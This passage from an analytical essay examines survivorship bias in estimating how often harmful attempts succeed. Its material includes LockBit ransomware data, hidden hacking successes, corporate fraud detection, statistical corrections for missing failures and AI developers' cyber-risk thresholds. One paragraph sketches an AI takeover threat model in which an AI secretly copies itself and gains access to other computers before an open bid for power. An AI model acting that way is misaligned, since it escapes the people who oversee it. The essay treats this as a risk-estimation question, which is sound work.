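Police have sometimes obtained a much better denominator by breaking into criminals' computers. LockBit is a gang that supplies ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep about 80% of the ransom. An international police operation got into LockBit's systems in early 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners identified 194 affiliates up to that February, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

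Of the 194 affiliates who joined, 148 built attacks and 119 negotiated with victims. Apparently 39 of those negotiators never received a ransom, which leaves 80 who did. The success rate was therefore about 41% among everyone who joined, 54% among those who built an attack and 67% among those who negotiated. Up to 114 people paid thousands to join and made nothing.

Counting attacks gives a lower rate of negotiation than counting affiliates. Computer Weekly reports that LockBit carried out more than 7,000 attacks from June 2022 onwards and drew at least 2,110 victims, or about 30%, into some degree of negotiation, whereas 61% of affiliates had negotiated with at least one victim. If affiliates prepared some of the 7,000 attacks but never launched them, the rate per launched attack would be higher.

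These figures are unusually good because the police could see affiliates who had achieved nothing. News reports about LockBit's victims would have missed most of these affiliates, just as the standard datasets miss most of Uganda's short-lived rebel groups. But the list only includes people who had joined a professional criminal operation, so it omits would-be hackers who gave up earlier. The police also have an interest in persuading criminals that ransomware doesn't pay.

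LockBit started up again, and in May 2025 someone hacked it and published its internal database. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues examined the leak, which covers just over four months, in *Inside LockBit* (2025). The database contained 59,975 Bitcoin addresses for collecting money, of which 19 (0.03%) had received any. The gang had given victims 25 different addresses in chats, and 19 of those (76%) had received money.

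Neither figure measures how often LockBit's attacks succeeded. The gang's software had probably generated most of the 60,000 addresses in advance, and victims who received a payment address had already started to negotiate. The database also contained 208 negotiation chats. If each of the 19 paid addresses from the chats belonged to a different victim, about 9% of chats led to a payment. That is closer to a useful success rate, though in many chats the victim never wrote anything.

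LockBit also threatens to publish stolen data if a victim refuses to pay. A public list of its victims is therefore likely to contain mostly cases where the break-in worked but the extortion failed. The criminals succeed most when a victim pays quickly and keeps quiet, and those cases are the hardest to find.

### Successes that nobody notices

Survivorship bias usually makes people overlook failures. With covert acts, people may overlook successes instead, because failure is often what exposes the actor. For example, a list of known spies drawn from court cases and newspapers would miss those who were never caught, so it could make espionage look harder than it is.

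How often a successful hack stays hidden depends on what the attacker wants. Criminals who lock all of a company's files and demand money need the company to notice. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the attack 44% of the time. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, attackers told the victim in 14% of cases, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52%, and outsiders told them in the remaining 34%. Some of the victims told by outsiders might never have found out otherwise.

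Someone who only copies files leaves the originals in place and has every reason to keep quiet. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases, but 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases of North Koreans who had got IT jobs under false pretences. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an attacker hidden access, lasted an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by then they can't tell how the intruder got in.

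The delay in discovering break-ins can by itself distort a yearly count. Suppose break-ins start at a steady rate throughout the year, and a researcher counts the known ones on 31 December. If each takes 14 days to discover, the count will include 96% of that year's break-ins. It will include about two-thirds if each takes 122 days, and none if each takes 393 days.

Even 393 days may be too low an estimate of the typical delay in cases of this kind, because Mandiant can measure the delay only for break-ins that someone eventually discovered.

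The usual bias could reverse if successes stay hidden more often than failures. In an invented example, spies run 100 campaigns, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. Defenders discover 15 of the successes and 20 of the failures. The record then shows a success rate of 43% (15 of 35), although the true rate is 60%.

Spies' failures can also go unnoticed. A spy may look over a well-defended network and decide not to attack it, or a filter may delete a spy's email without anyone realising who sent it. Nobody knows whether spies' failures come to light more often than their successes, but this is a serious possibility for spying, though not for conquest.

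Some of the hackers nobody has caught are probably among the most brilliant, but a mediocre hacker can also stay hidden in a company that never checks. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack, compared with 42% in the smallest category, and DSIT and the Home Office suggest that smaller organisations may be worse at spotting them. So hidden successes could make the capability needed for a hack look either too high or too low.

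### An estimate of hidden fraud

Economists have managed to estimate how many successes are missing from the record of another secret activity, corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, took advantage of the sudden collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies. (This Dyck is a finance scholar, not the reviewer of books about the conquistadors.)

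Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. All of Andersen's other clients then came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. Journalists and investors had strong reasons to search these clients' accounts for the next Enron. Nobody had expected this, so the companies couldn't have cleaned up their behaviour in advance.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They looked for misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their method rests on two assumptions:

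1. Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed all of the fraud at Andersen's former clients.

If both are true, the discovery rate at Andersen's former clients is the true rate of fraud, and dividing the rate at other companies by it gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light:

share detected = discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients

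One measure was the number of companies that had to correct their published accounts for reasons other than clerical errors. The published totals and ratio imply that, of 168 such cases, 51 were at former Andersen clients and 117 were at other companies (14.4% and 4.9% of each group). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so only about a third of these problems would have come to light under normal scrutiny.

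A second measure, fraud exposed by auditors, gave 0.29, based on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures gave a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Two broader measures gave 0.47 and 0.52, but they included misconduct that new auditors were less likely to uncover, or that regulators had little reason to pursue once Andersen was gone.

In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that about 10% were committing fraud (confidence interval 7% to 14%). These frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before a court could decide whether they had meant to deceive.

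Despite Andersen's reputation after Enron, the evidence supports the first assumption. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. If they had committed fraud 1.5 times as often, the share detected would be 50% instead of 33%. A repeat of the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, found no significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that the scrutiny had uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner.

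The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, which means that even more fraud went undetected than estimated. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share normally detected would fall from 33% to about 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound.

People who know only about exposed frauds might conclude that fraudsters always get caught, though about two in three don't. Looking only at famous conquerors can have the opposite effect, making success seem more common than it is.

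Security researchers could try something similar if an event unrelated to whether organisations had been hacked forced some of them to inspect their networks thoroughly. They can't apply the one-third figure for fraud to hacking, because finding an intruder in a computer network is a different problem from finding a lie in a company's accounts. The fraud estimate also isn't a success rate for attempted fraud, since it doesn't count executives who planned a fraud and then gave up.

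### When does each bias win?

Hidden successes cancel out hidden failures only if the record contains the same share of each. Suppose a record lists ten successes and ten failures, and only a third of successes ever become known, so there were 30. If a third of failures also become known, the recorded success rate of 50% is correct. If every failure becomes known, the true rate is 75%. But if only one failure in 100 does, there were 1,000 failures, and the true rate is about 3%.

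| Aim | Visibility of success | Visibility of failure | Recorded success rate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Almost total | High for large expeditions, lower for small ones | Somewhat too high |
| Coup | Almost total | High for open attempts, low for abandoned plots | Roughly right for open attempts, too high for plots |
| Theft of money, including by ransomware | High to the victim, lower to the public | Very low | Much too high |
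| Espionage | Low, and often delayed | Uncertain | Possibly too low per campaign, too high per message |

A conqueror or coup leader can't rule a country without people finding out, so there are hardly any hidden successes to offset the missing failures. Theft is less clear-cut. Victims usually notice when money disappears, even if they don't tell anyone, but they ignore or never see most failed attempts. Hidden thefts would have to be extremely common to offset those failures.

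Espionage is the most likely exception, but even there the answer depends on what we count as an attempt. A spy agency may send thousands of messages that fail for each one that succeeds, so a few undiscovered break-ins will barely change the success rate per message. There are far fewer failures if we count campaigns against particular targets, and the undiscovered successes could easily outweigh them.

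An AI attempting a takeover might begin by secretly copying itself or gaining access to other computers, and later make an open bid for power. The human record probably makes the open stage look easier than it is, because so many failed plots are missing from it. But it could make the secret stage look harder than it is, because the most successful intrusions would go unnoticed and so be missing too.

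## How should failed attempts enter a threshold estimate?

An analyst with records of both successes and failures can estimate the success curve and read the capability threshold off it. A sample of the failures is enough if the analyst knows roughly what share of all attempts succeeded, because a simple correction then accounts for the failures left out.

Suppose 400 captains each tried once to conquer a territory and 20 succeeded, a base rate of 5%. Each captain has a capability score, usually between 0 and 10. The successful captains average 6.5 points and the failed ones 3.5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.7. A historian wants to know how capable a captain had to be to succeed, but has time to research only 40 of the 400.

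### The procedure

1. State the aim and decide what counts as success before looking at any cases. "Taking power" could mean holding the palace for a week or ruling for ten years.
2. Choose the stage at which an attempt begins. For coups, starting at the plot instead of the open attempt lowers the recorded success rate from 54% to 41%. Someone worried about an actor who has already gathered allies should start at the later stage.
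3. Gather all the successes, and either all the failures or a random sample of them.
4. Score each actor's capability at the chosen stage, without looking at what happened next.
5. Fit a success curve to the scores and outcomes, then correct its level for any failures left out.
6. Read off the capability at which the curve reaches the stated chance of success, and report how uncertain that figure is.

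The second step takes more judgement than it seems to. The Cline Center, for example, first counted a December 2022 event in Brazil as an attempted coup, then reclassified it in an update of its data.

For the third step, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain that a sample of failures is usually enough because, when successes are rare, each success adds much more information than another failure does. Their example dataset has 303,814 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of them (0.34%) are wars. A researcher who collected all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful observations could save up to 99% of the variable cost of gathering data and lose little precision.

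One suggested approach is to start with equal numbers of successes and failures, then add failures until the estimates are precise enough. Collecting more than two to five times as many failures as successes is seldom worthwhile.

The failures have to come from the same population as the successes. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, because the patients also sought medical care and got the right tests. A historian who found successful captains in chronicles and failed ones in lawsuits would have a similar problem. People mostly sue those who have some money, so the lawsuits would underrepresent poor captains who failed.

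### Correcting the level of the curve

The usual way to fit a success curve is logistic regression, which works with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The model assumes that each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same amount:

ln(odds of success) = α + β × capability

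The intercept, α, sets the level of the curve, and the slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success rises with capability.

The historian picks all 20 successes and a random 20 of the 380 failures. With typical samples, the fitted intercept would be about −5 and the slope about 1, so a captain with 5 points would seem to have a 50% chance of success. This estimate is too high because the sample includes every success but only one failure in 19. Among all captains with 5 points, there was one success for every 19 failures, a 5% chance.

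The slope doesn't have this problem. Suppose that at some lower score there was one success for every 190 failures. The sample will contain one success for every ten failures at that score, and one for every failure at 5 points. Sampling has multiplied the odds by 19 at both scores, so the odds at 5 points are still ten times the odds at the lower score. Multiplying the odds by 19 adds 2.94 to their natural logarithm, so the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same.

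King and Zeng's correction moves it back down:

corrected α = fitted α − ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the true success rate and ȳ is the share of successes in the sample. With 20 successes, 20 failures and a τ of 5%, the correction is ln[(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5)] = ln 19, or 2.94. Subtracting it lowers the intercept to −7.94 and turns a fitted chance of 50% into 5%.

Epidemiologists have used this method for decades, because they often compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't.

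To find a threshold, the historian solves the equation for capability at the stated chance of success, p:

threshold = (ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − α) ÷ β

| Stated chance of success | Threshold before correction | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 10.1 |

Every threshold rises by 2.94 points, which is the correction divided by the slope. The rise would be 1.5 points with a slope of 2 and 5.9 points with a slope of 0.5. So leaving out failures distorts the estimated threshold most where capability has the least effect on the result.

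The corrected thresholds are still rough. Even if the logistic model is exactly right, a sample of 20 successes and 20 failures gives the 50% threshold a standard error of about one point, so the true figure could easily be 6.5 or 9.5.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

The correction does not change the slope if the true curve is logistic. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cites a proof that no other type of curve has this property.

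The shape of the success curve matters most when the threshold is set at a low chance of success. In the luck model with its bar at 3, the success curve comes from a bell curve and isn't logistic. According to *Linear Model and Extensions*, a logistic curve with a slope of 1.7 stays within one percentage point of a curve like that at every level of capability. Both give a 50% chance of success at a capability of 3, but the luck model reaches 1% at 0.67 and the logistic curve at 0.30. A government worried about small chances of catastrophe would care about that difference, and it would take a great many attempts to tell which curve was right.

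A worse problem arises when one trait helps some actors and harms others. *Local Case-Control Sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) gives an invented example in which oatmeal protects most people from a rare disease but greatly increases the risk for the 10% with a family history of it. A model that allows oatmeal only one effect for everybody estimates that people who eat it have about four times the odds of disease when fitted to the whole population, but less than half the odds when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Correcting the intercept doesn't undo this reversal.

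Boldness might have helped conquistadors who found a rich empire and killed those who marched into a swamp. The best solution is to model the two situations separately. If there are too few cases for that, the historian can use an alternative that King and Zeng describe, which copes better with a badly shaped curve. The historian weights each success by τ ÷ ȳ and each failure by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − ȳ) before fitting, where τ is the share of successes among all attempts and ȳ is their share in the sample. If τ is 5% and ȳ is 50%, a success counts as 0.1 of a case and a failure as 1.9, which restores the true proportions. The usual standard errors are badly wrong for weighted data, so the historian would also need a corrected version.

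### Failures that nobody recorded

The historian chose to leave out 360 failures and knew how many there were. Usually, some failures are missing because nobody wrote them down. The arithmetic is the same, with the recording rates in place of the historian's choices:

true odds = recorded odds × (recording rate of failures ÷ recording rate of successes)

The coup data contain 472 successes and 689 failures and foiled plots, so the recorded odds of success are 0.685 and the success rate is 41%. If researchers know about every success but only half of the failures and plots, the true odds are 0.685 × 0.5, or about 0.34, and the success rate is about 26%.

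| Share of failures and plots recorded | True number of failures and plots | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 689 | 41% |
| 75% | 919 | 34% |
| 50% | 1,378 | 26% |
| 25% | 2,756 | 15% |
| 10% | 6,890 | 6% |

The correction depends only on the ratio of the rates at which failures and successes are recorded. For spying, failures could be recorded at a higher rate than successes, and the correction would then raise the estimated success rate.

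The two corrections can be added. If the historian's 5% base rate came from archives that contained every success but only half of the failures, the intercept would have to fall by another ln 2, or 0.69, for a total drop of 3.64. A fitted chance of 50% would become 2.6%, and every threshold would rise by another 0.7 points.

Recording rates are hard to measure, but comparing two lists gives a rough estimate. Suppose one list has 300 failed coups, another has 200, and 120 are on both. The first list contains 120 of the 200 on the second, so its recording rate is about 60%, and there were probably about 500 failed coups in all. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them are in a second catch.

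This works only if the lists are independent, and coup lists aren't. The Center for Systemic Peace checked its list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some of the cases it had missed. Researchers also tend to search the same newspapers. A coup in one list is therefore more likely to be in the other, so the comparison will overestimate the recording rate. The estimate can still serve as an upper limit.

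The formula also assumes that the recording rate doesn't depend on capability, which is doubtful for conquest, since small failed expeditions are the most likely to go unrecorded. Fithian and Hastie show that when the rate does vary with capability, the curve shifts by a different amount at each level, which changes its slope as well as its position.

Suppose the archives contain all the failures of captains with 8 points but only a tenth of the failures of captains with 2 points, and that the recording rate changes by a constant factor per point in between. The slope of the curve would fall from 1 to about 0.6. The 50% threshold would hardly move, but the 1% threshold would drop from 3.3 points to about 0.5, so an analyst using these archives would greatly exaggerate the danger from the weakest captains.

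### Estimates from a handful of cases

Most lists of conquests have far fewer than 400 cases, which is too few to justify fitting an elaborate curve. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events for each variable in a logistic regression, and up to 50 if the analyst uses the same data to choose the variables. Twenty successes are therefore enough for one or two measures of capability. Separating the effects of weapons, allies, experience and cunning would require far more.

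Logistic regression also tends to underestimate the chance of rare events in small samples. King and Zeng explain that when there are only a few successes, the weakest of them is usually stronger than the weakest actor who could have succeeded, so the fitted curve starts to rise at too high a strength. By their rough formula for a simple case, a true chance of 5% would be estimated at about 4% in a sample with two successes in 40 attempts. The formula gives no bias when successes and failures are equal in number.

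King and Zeng also say we should raise estimates of small chances when the curve is uncertain, because the true chance can be much higher than a small estimate but not much lower. In the captains example, the corrected curve gives someone with 2 points a 0.26% chance of success. Allowing for the uncertainty in a sample of 40 raises the estimate to about 0.4%.

Sometimes every success in a small sample scores higher than every failure. Ordinary logistic regression then can't settle on an estimate, because a steeper curve always fits better. Statisticians often use David Firth's adjustment, which always gives an answer. But *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021) warns that the adjustment makes rare events look too likely on average, and describes a correction to the intercept.

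If there are too few cases for any curve, the analyst can still estimate a single success rate for actors of similar capability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a convenient method based on the beta distribution, which represents beliefs about an unknown rate. The analyst's initial beliefs count as *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures. After *r* real successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is

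(a + r) ÷ (a + b + n)

Assuming at the start that all success rates are equally likely has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The six Spanish successes in 17 attempts then give an estimate of 7 ÷ 19, or 37%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is between 17% and 59%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 17 attempts weren't independent.

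The same method can predict the results of a group of attempts, using the beta-binomial distribution. If the success rate were known to be 37%, ten new attempts would all fail about 1.0% of the time. Because the rate is uncertain and could be much lower, the chance that all ten fail is about 2.7%. This uncertainty also makes a long run of successes more likely.

The first Spanish attacks on the Aztec and Inca empires both succeeded, but two successes in two attempts don't imply a success rate of 100%. An analyst who initially considered all success rates equally likely would estimate 75%, with a range from 29% to 99%. One who expected about one attempt in ten to succeed, and held that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten attempts, would estimate 25%. With only two cases, the estimate depends more on the analyst's initial beliefs than on the evidence, so the analyst should state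 those beliefs.

### When nobody has succeeded

A record with no successes doesn't prove that success is impossible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If something hasn't happened in *n* tries, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is because an event with a 3 ÷ *n* chance of happening on each try has only about a 5% chance of never happening in *n* independent tries.

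None of the 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda after 1986 took power. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 19% for the success rate of such groups, and an exact calculation gives 17%, so the record can't rule out a chance of one in six. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Few harmful feats have that many recorded attempts, so history alone can seldom show that people with a given capability have less than a 1% chance of success.

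Other knowledge can sometimes narrow the range. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new drug given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. By the rule, up to 1.8% of patients might react. But an older drug for the same purpose had caused a reaction in only 0.15% of patients. A doctor who expected the new drug to be similar could reasonably estimate a rate of 0.02%, and be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%. A threat analyst could similarly use data on a well-studied feat known to be about as hard as the one nobody has achieved.

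Using an upper limit for an unknown rate can understate a danger. One co-author's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder in an experimental programme. She was the first baby to do so, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Taking the upper limit, 3 ÷ 13,000, as the rate of false alarms gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. A better estimate of that rate, based on what experts knew about the test, gave her a 5.3% chance. The upper limit had overstated the rate of false alarms, which made the disorder seem about a third as likely as it was.

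Threat analysts could make a similar mistake if an AI system passed a test that no human has ever passed. An analyst who assumed the highest human success rate consistent with the record would underestimate how far the AI had surpassed people.

### When nobody knows how many failed

King and Zeng's correction needs a value for τ, which the record often doesn't contain. In a later paper, *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies* (2002), they explain that if τ could take any value, a sample chosen by outcome gives no information about the chance of success at any particular level of capability. But people nearly always know something about τ, so King and Zeng recommend stating a range that it must fall within and working out the results at both ends.

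They illustrate this with made-up figures for heart disease. In a study, smokers are 60% of the people with heart disease and 49% of the people without it. If we know only that between 5% and 15% of the population has heart disease, the risk is between 6% and 18% for smokers and between 4% and 12% for everyone else.

The historian could do the same with the captains. If τ is between 1% and 10%, the 50% threshold is between 7.2 and 9.6 points, and the 1% threshold is between 2.6 and 5.0. These ranges are wide, but even their lower ends are more than two points above the uncorrected thresholds of 5.0 and 0.4. An analyst who is sure that at least 90% of attempts failed therefore knows that the uncorrected thresholds are much too low, even without knowing how many failed.

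One end of the range for τ is often easy to find. When successes can't be hidden, as with conquests and coups, the recorded success rate is the highest the true rate could be, since further research can only add failures. To find the other end, the analyst needs an upper limit on the number of attempts. The supply of ships or soldiers might provide one for large expeditions, because each needed hundreds of men. There is no comparable limit on the number of officers who privately discuss a coup.

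Some conclusions hold whatever τ is. The slope tells the historian that three extra points of capability multiply the odds of success by about 20, and the sample is enough to estimate that. King and Zeng also derive a limit on how much the chance itself can rise, using the odds ratio (OR), which is the 20 in this example:

largest possible rise = (√OR − 1) ÷ (√OR + 1)

Three extra points can therefore raise a captain's chance of success by at most 64 percentage points, and one extra point by at most 24. If human attempts are a fair guide to the slope, someone comparing a new AI system with the previous one could say how much the odds of success had changed without knowing how many people ever tried.

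### Scoring capability without hindsight

So far, the capability scores have been treated as accurate. But historians have to infer these scores from documents, and hindsight can lead them to rate winners too high and losers too low.

The curve's slope is easy to calculate when the scores of successes and of failures follow bell curves of equal width. It equals the gap between the two averages divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For the captains, the gap and the variance are both 3, so the slope is 1.

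Now suppose hindsight adds half a point to each winner's score and subtracts half a point from each loser's. The gap grows to 4 and the slope to 1.33. After King and Zeng's correction, the 50% threshold is 7.2 instead of 7.9, and the 1% threshold is 3.8 instead of 3.3. Hindsight therefore makes strong actors seem more likely to succeed than they were, and weak ones more likely to fail.

Hindsight can also make capability appear to affect success when it doesn't. If the winners and losers had been equally capable, the same half-point errors would produce a slope of 0.33, so each point of capability would seem to raise the odds of success by 40%.

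Careless scoring has the opposite effect, even if it is unbiased. Random errors with a standard deviation of one point would flatten the slope to 0.75, raise the 50% threshold to 8.9 and lower the 1% threshold to 2.8.

Historians can limit hindsight bias by scoring only what was recorded before the attempt began, such as the number of men and ships or the captain's years of service. Someone else can remove names and dates from the records and mix the successes with the failures before the historians see them. If two people score each captain separately, the differences between their scores will show how large the random errors are.

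This is hardest for cunning, the trait that matters most in the argument about AI. Kokotajlo attributes much of the conquerors' success to it, but muster rolls don't record it. Scorers could use a captain's record in earlier negotiations, but there may not be one, and anyone who reads about a captain taking an emperor hostage will recognise him even if his name is changed.

Winners and losers should also be scored on what they had at the start of the attempt. If Cortés's attempt began when he landed, his score should reflect the 500 men he landed with, because recruiting the rest of his army was part of what he achieved. Counting the allies that winners gained along the way, but only what losers had when they set out, would treat part of the winners' success as a cause of it.

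### Where the curve stops being a guide

The choice of reference class can move a threshold as much as any of these corrections. Reasonable ways of counting the Spanish expeditions gave success rates from 12% to 71%. If the historian kept the same fitted curve and used each figure in turn as τ, the thresholds would differ by almost three points. Statistics can't settle which figure is right, but the analyst can at least report the threshold for each.

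Defences also change over time. An empire that had heard how the Aztecs and Incas fell might have kept its ruler well away from visitors. If better defences halved every attacker's odds, each threshold in the captains example would rise by 0.7 points. Analysts can restrict the data to recent attempts or add a measure of the defences to the model, but either choice leaves less data for each quantity they estimate. The curve is also based only on people who made an attempt, and those who stayed at home may have had worse chances at the same level of capability.

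Estimates of high thresholds depend on very few cases. Of the 400 captains, we would expect only about six to score above 7.9, where the chance of success reaches 50%. The 90% threshold of 10.1 is probably higher than any captain's score, so the historian can calculate it only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape above the highest observed score.

There may be no 90% threshold, because some failures have nothing to do with the attacker's ability. A logistic curve can't reflect this, since it always approaches 100% as ability rises. Four of the 17 Spanish expeditions found no rich state to conquer. If that share was typical of the places captains could choose, and no amount of skill would have helped them choose better, even a perfect captain would have succeeded only about 76% of the time.

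Extrapolating to AI is harder still, since an AI might differ from every captain in ways the score doesn't measure. The score is based on men, ships and years of service, so it's unclear how to rate a system that can copy itself or hold a thousand negotiations at once, or one that knows more than any captain did but can't physically enter a palace. An analyst would have to choose a rating before using the curve, and the human record isn't enough to decide it.

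## Do current AI risk assessments count failed attempts?

Most AI risk assessments don't count failed attempts directly. The thresholds that AI developers publish usually describe an attacker or a feat and give no success rate. Some risk models include failed attacks but rely on estimates of how many there are. Tests of AI systems record every failure, but so far most have been run on simulated networks that nobody is defending. The examples below all concern hacking, which is easier to quantify than most harms people fear from AI.

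### Thresholds that name a level of human skill

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for hacking operations with levels from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) matches nine attack scenarios to these levels.

| Level | Kind of operation | Scenarios |
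|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts by hobbyists | Email fraud |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing and selling access |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs, with about ten people and $1 million | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
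| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Espionage |

An OC level describes who is attacking and what they have to work with, but not how often they succeed. A gang could be rated OC3 whether it breaks into half of the firms it attacks or one in fifty. A threshold such as "as capable as an OC3 gang" therefore gives a threat benchmark but omits the chance of success, which a capability threshold needs.

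AI developers mostly describe human skill in ordinary words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks that developers had published by late 2025. Amazon's threshold concerns AI that would let a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Microsoft has one level for AI that helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks, and a higher one that covers both novices exploiting major vulnerabilities and experts attacking well-defended targets. Meta looks for AI that can find flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what the AI could do without specifying a human skill level.

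None of these thresholds states a success rate as a number. The closest is from Magic, a company that develops AI for writing software. Magic would be concerned if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power had "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This specifies the actor, time, budget and aim, but not the most important quantity, the chance of success. The odds of success are nine times as high if "substantial" means 50% as they are if it means 10%.

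Jackson and colleagues criticise developers for treating thresholds as yes-or-no points and for using words like "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them. The numbers that appear mostly measure cost, time or damage. An early OpenAI framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed that figure.

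Aviation regulators are more precise. Under an American rule cited in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The rate is calculated over all flight hours, including those in which nothing went wrong.

OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, Critical, has no required success rate. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, unveiled on 3 September 2026, was the first model to reach that level. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had concluded from its tests and from expert opinion that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". That standard is cautious, and probably sensible when the possible harm is so large, but it concerns whether the model has the ability at all. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have decided differently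 if the model's attacks had failed nine times out of ten.

Naming a human level creates survivorship bias if someone chooses the level by looking at attacks that worked. Jackson and colleagues open with the case of a criminal of limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The case proves that this is possible, but we don't know how many other unskilled criminals tried the same thing and failed.

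### Multiplying attempts by their chance of success

Murray and Quarks, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, and their co-authors put failures into the calculation itself. For each of the nine scenarios, they estimate four quantities and multiply them:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

They divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 hacking tactics, and leave out any tactic the attack doesn't need. The attack succeeds only if every remaining step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier ones worked.

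These assessments first estimate a baseline for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The figures come from news coverage, government agencies, police, security companies and past cases. One expert reviewed each scenario.

In their baseline for ransomware against small firms, for example, the attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger group. They get into firms with 75 to 250 employees through known flaws in internet-facing software, then copy the firms' data, encrypt the files and demand money.

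Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by starting with about 200 of this size. They assume that 40% attack firms of this kind, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40. Each makes about 200 attempts a year. The table shows one gang's attempts at each of the nine steps that can fail.

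| Step | Chance of success | Attempts left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% | 120 |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 60 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 42 |
| Find the important systems | 85% | 36 |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 23 |
| Gather the data | 90% | 21 |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 19 |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 16 |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 13 |

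Multiplying the nine chances gives 6.4%. Only about 30% of the victims then pay, but the others still have to repair their systems, so each success costs a firm about $0.8 million on average. The yearly total is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

This implies about 128 successful attacks a year and 1,872 failures. A list of victims would include only the 128.

Because successful attacks are easier to study, an analyst may slightly overestimate the chance of success at every step, and these errors compound. If each step's true chance of success were a tenth lower than the estimate (54% instead of 60%, for example), the chance of completing all nine would fall from 6.4% to 2.5%.

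### Where the model's failures come from

Nobody observed those 1,872 failures. Murray and colleagues looked for figures on how often such gangs attempt an attack and couldn't find any, so they estimated the number in three ways:

1. They worked out that a gang of ten would have time for about 150 attempts a year.
2. Several sources suggested three or four successful attacks per person per year. Assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed, that makes about 35 attempts per person, or 350 per gang.
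3. They guessed that a gang needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of victims pay, that takes 400 attempts.

The final estimate is 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Two of the three methods start from successes and estimate the number of failures from an assumed success rate. The second and third methods assume that 10% of attempts succeed, while the first allows for up to 25% and the final calculation uses 6.4%.

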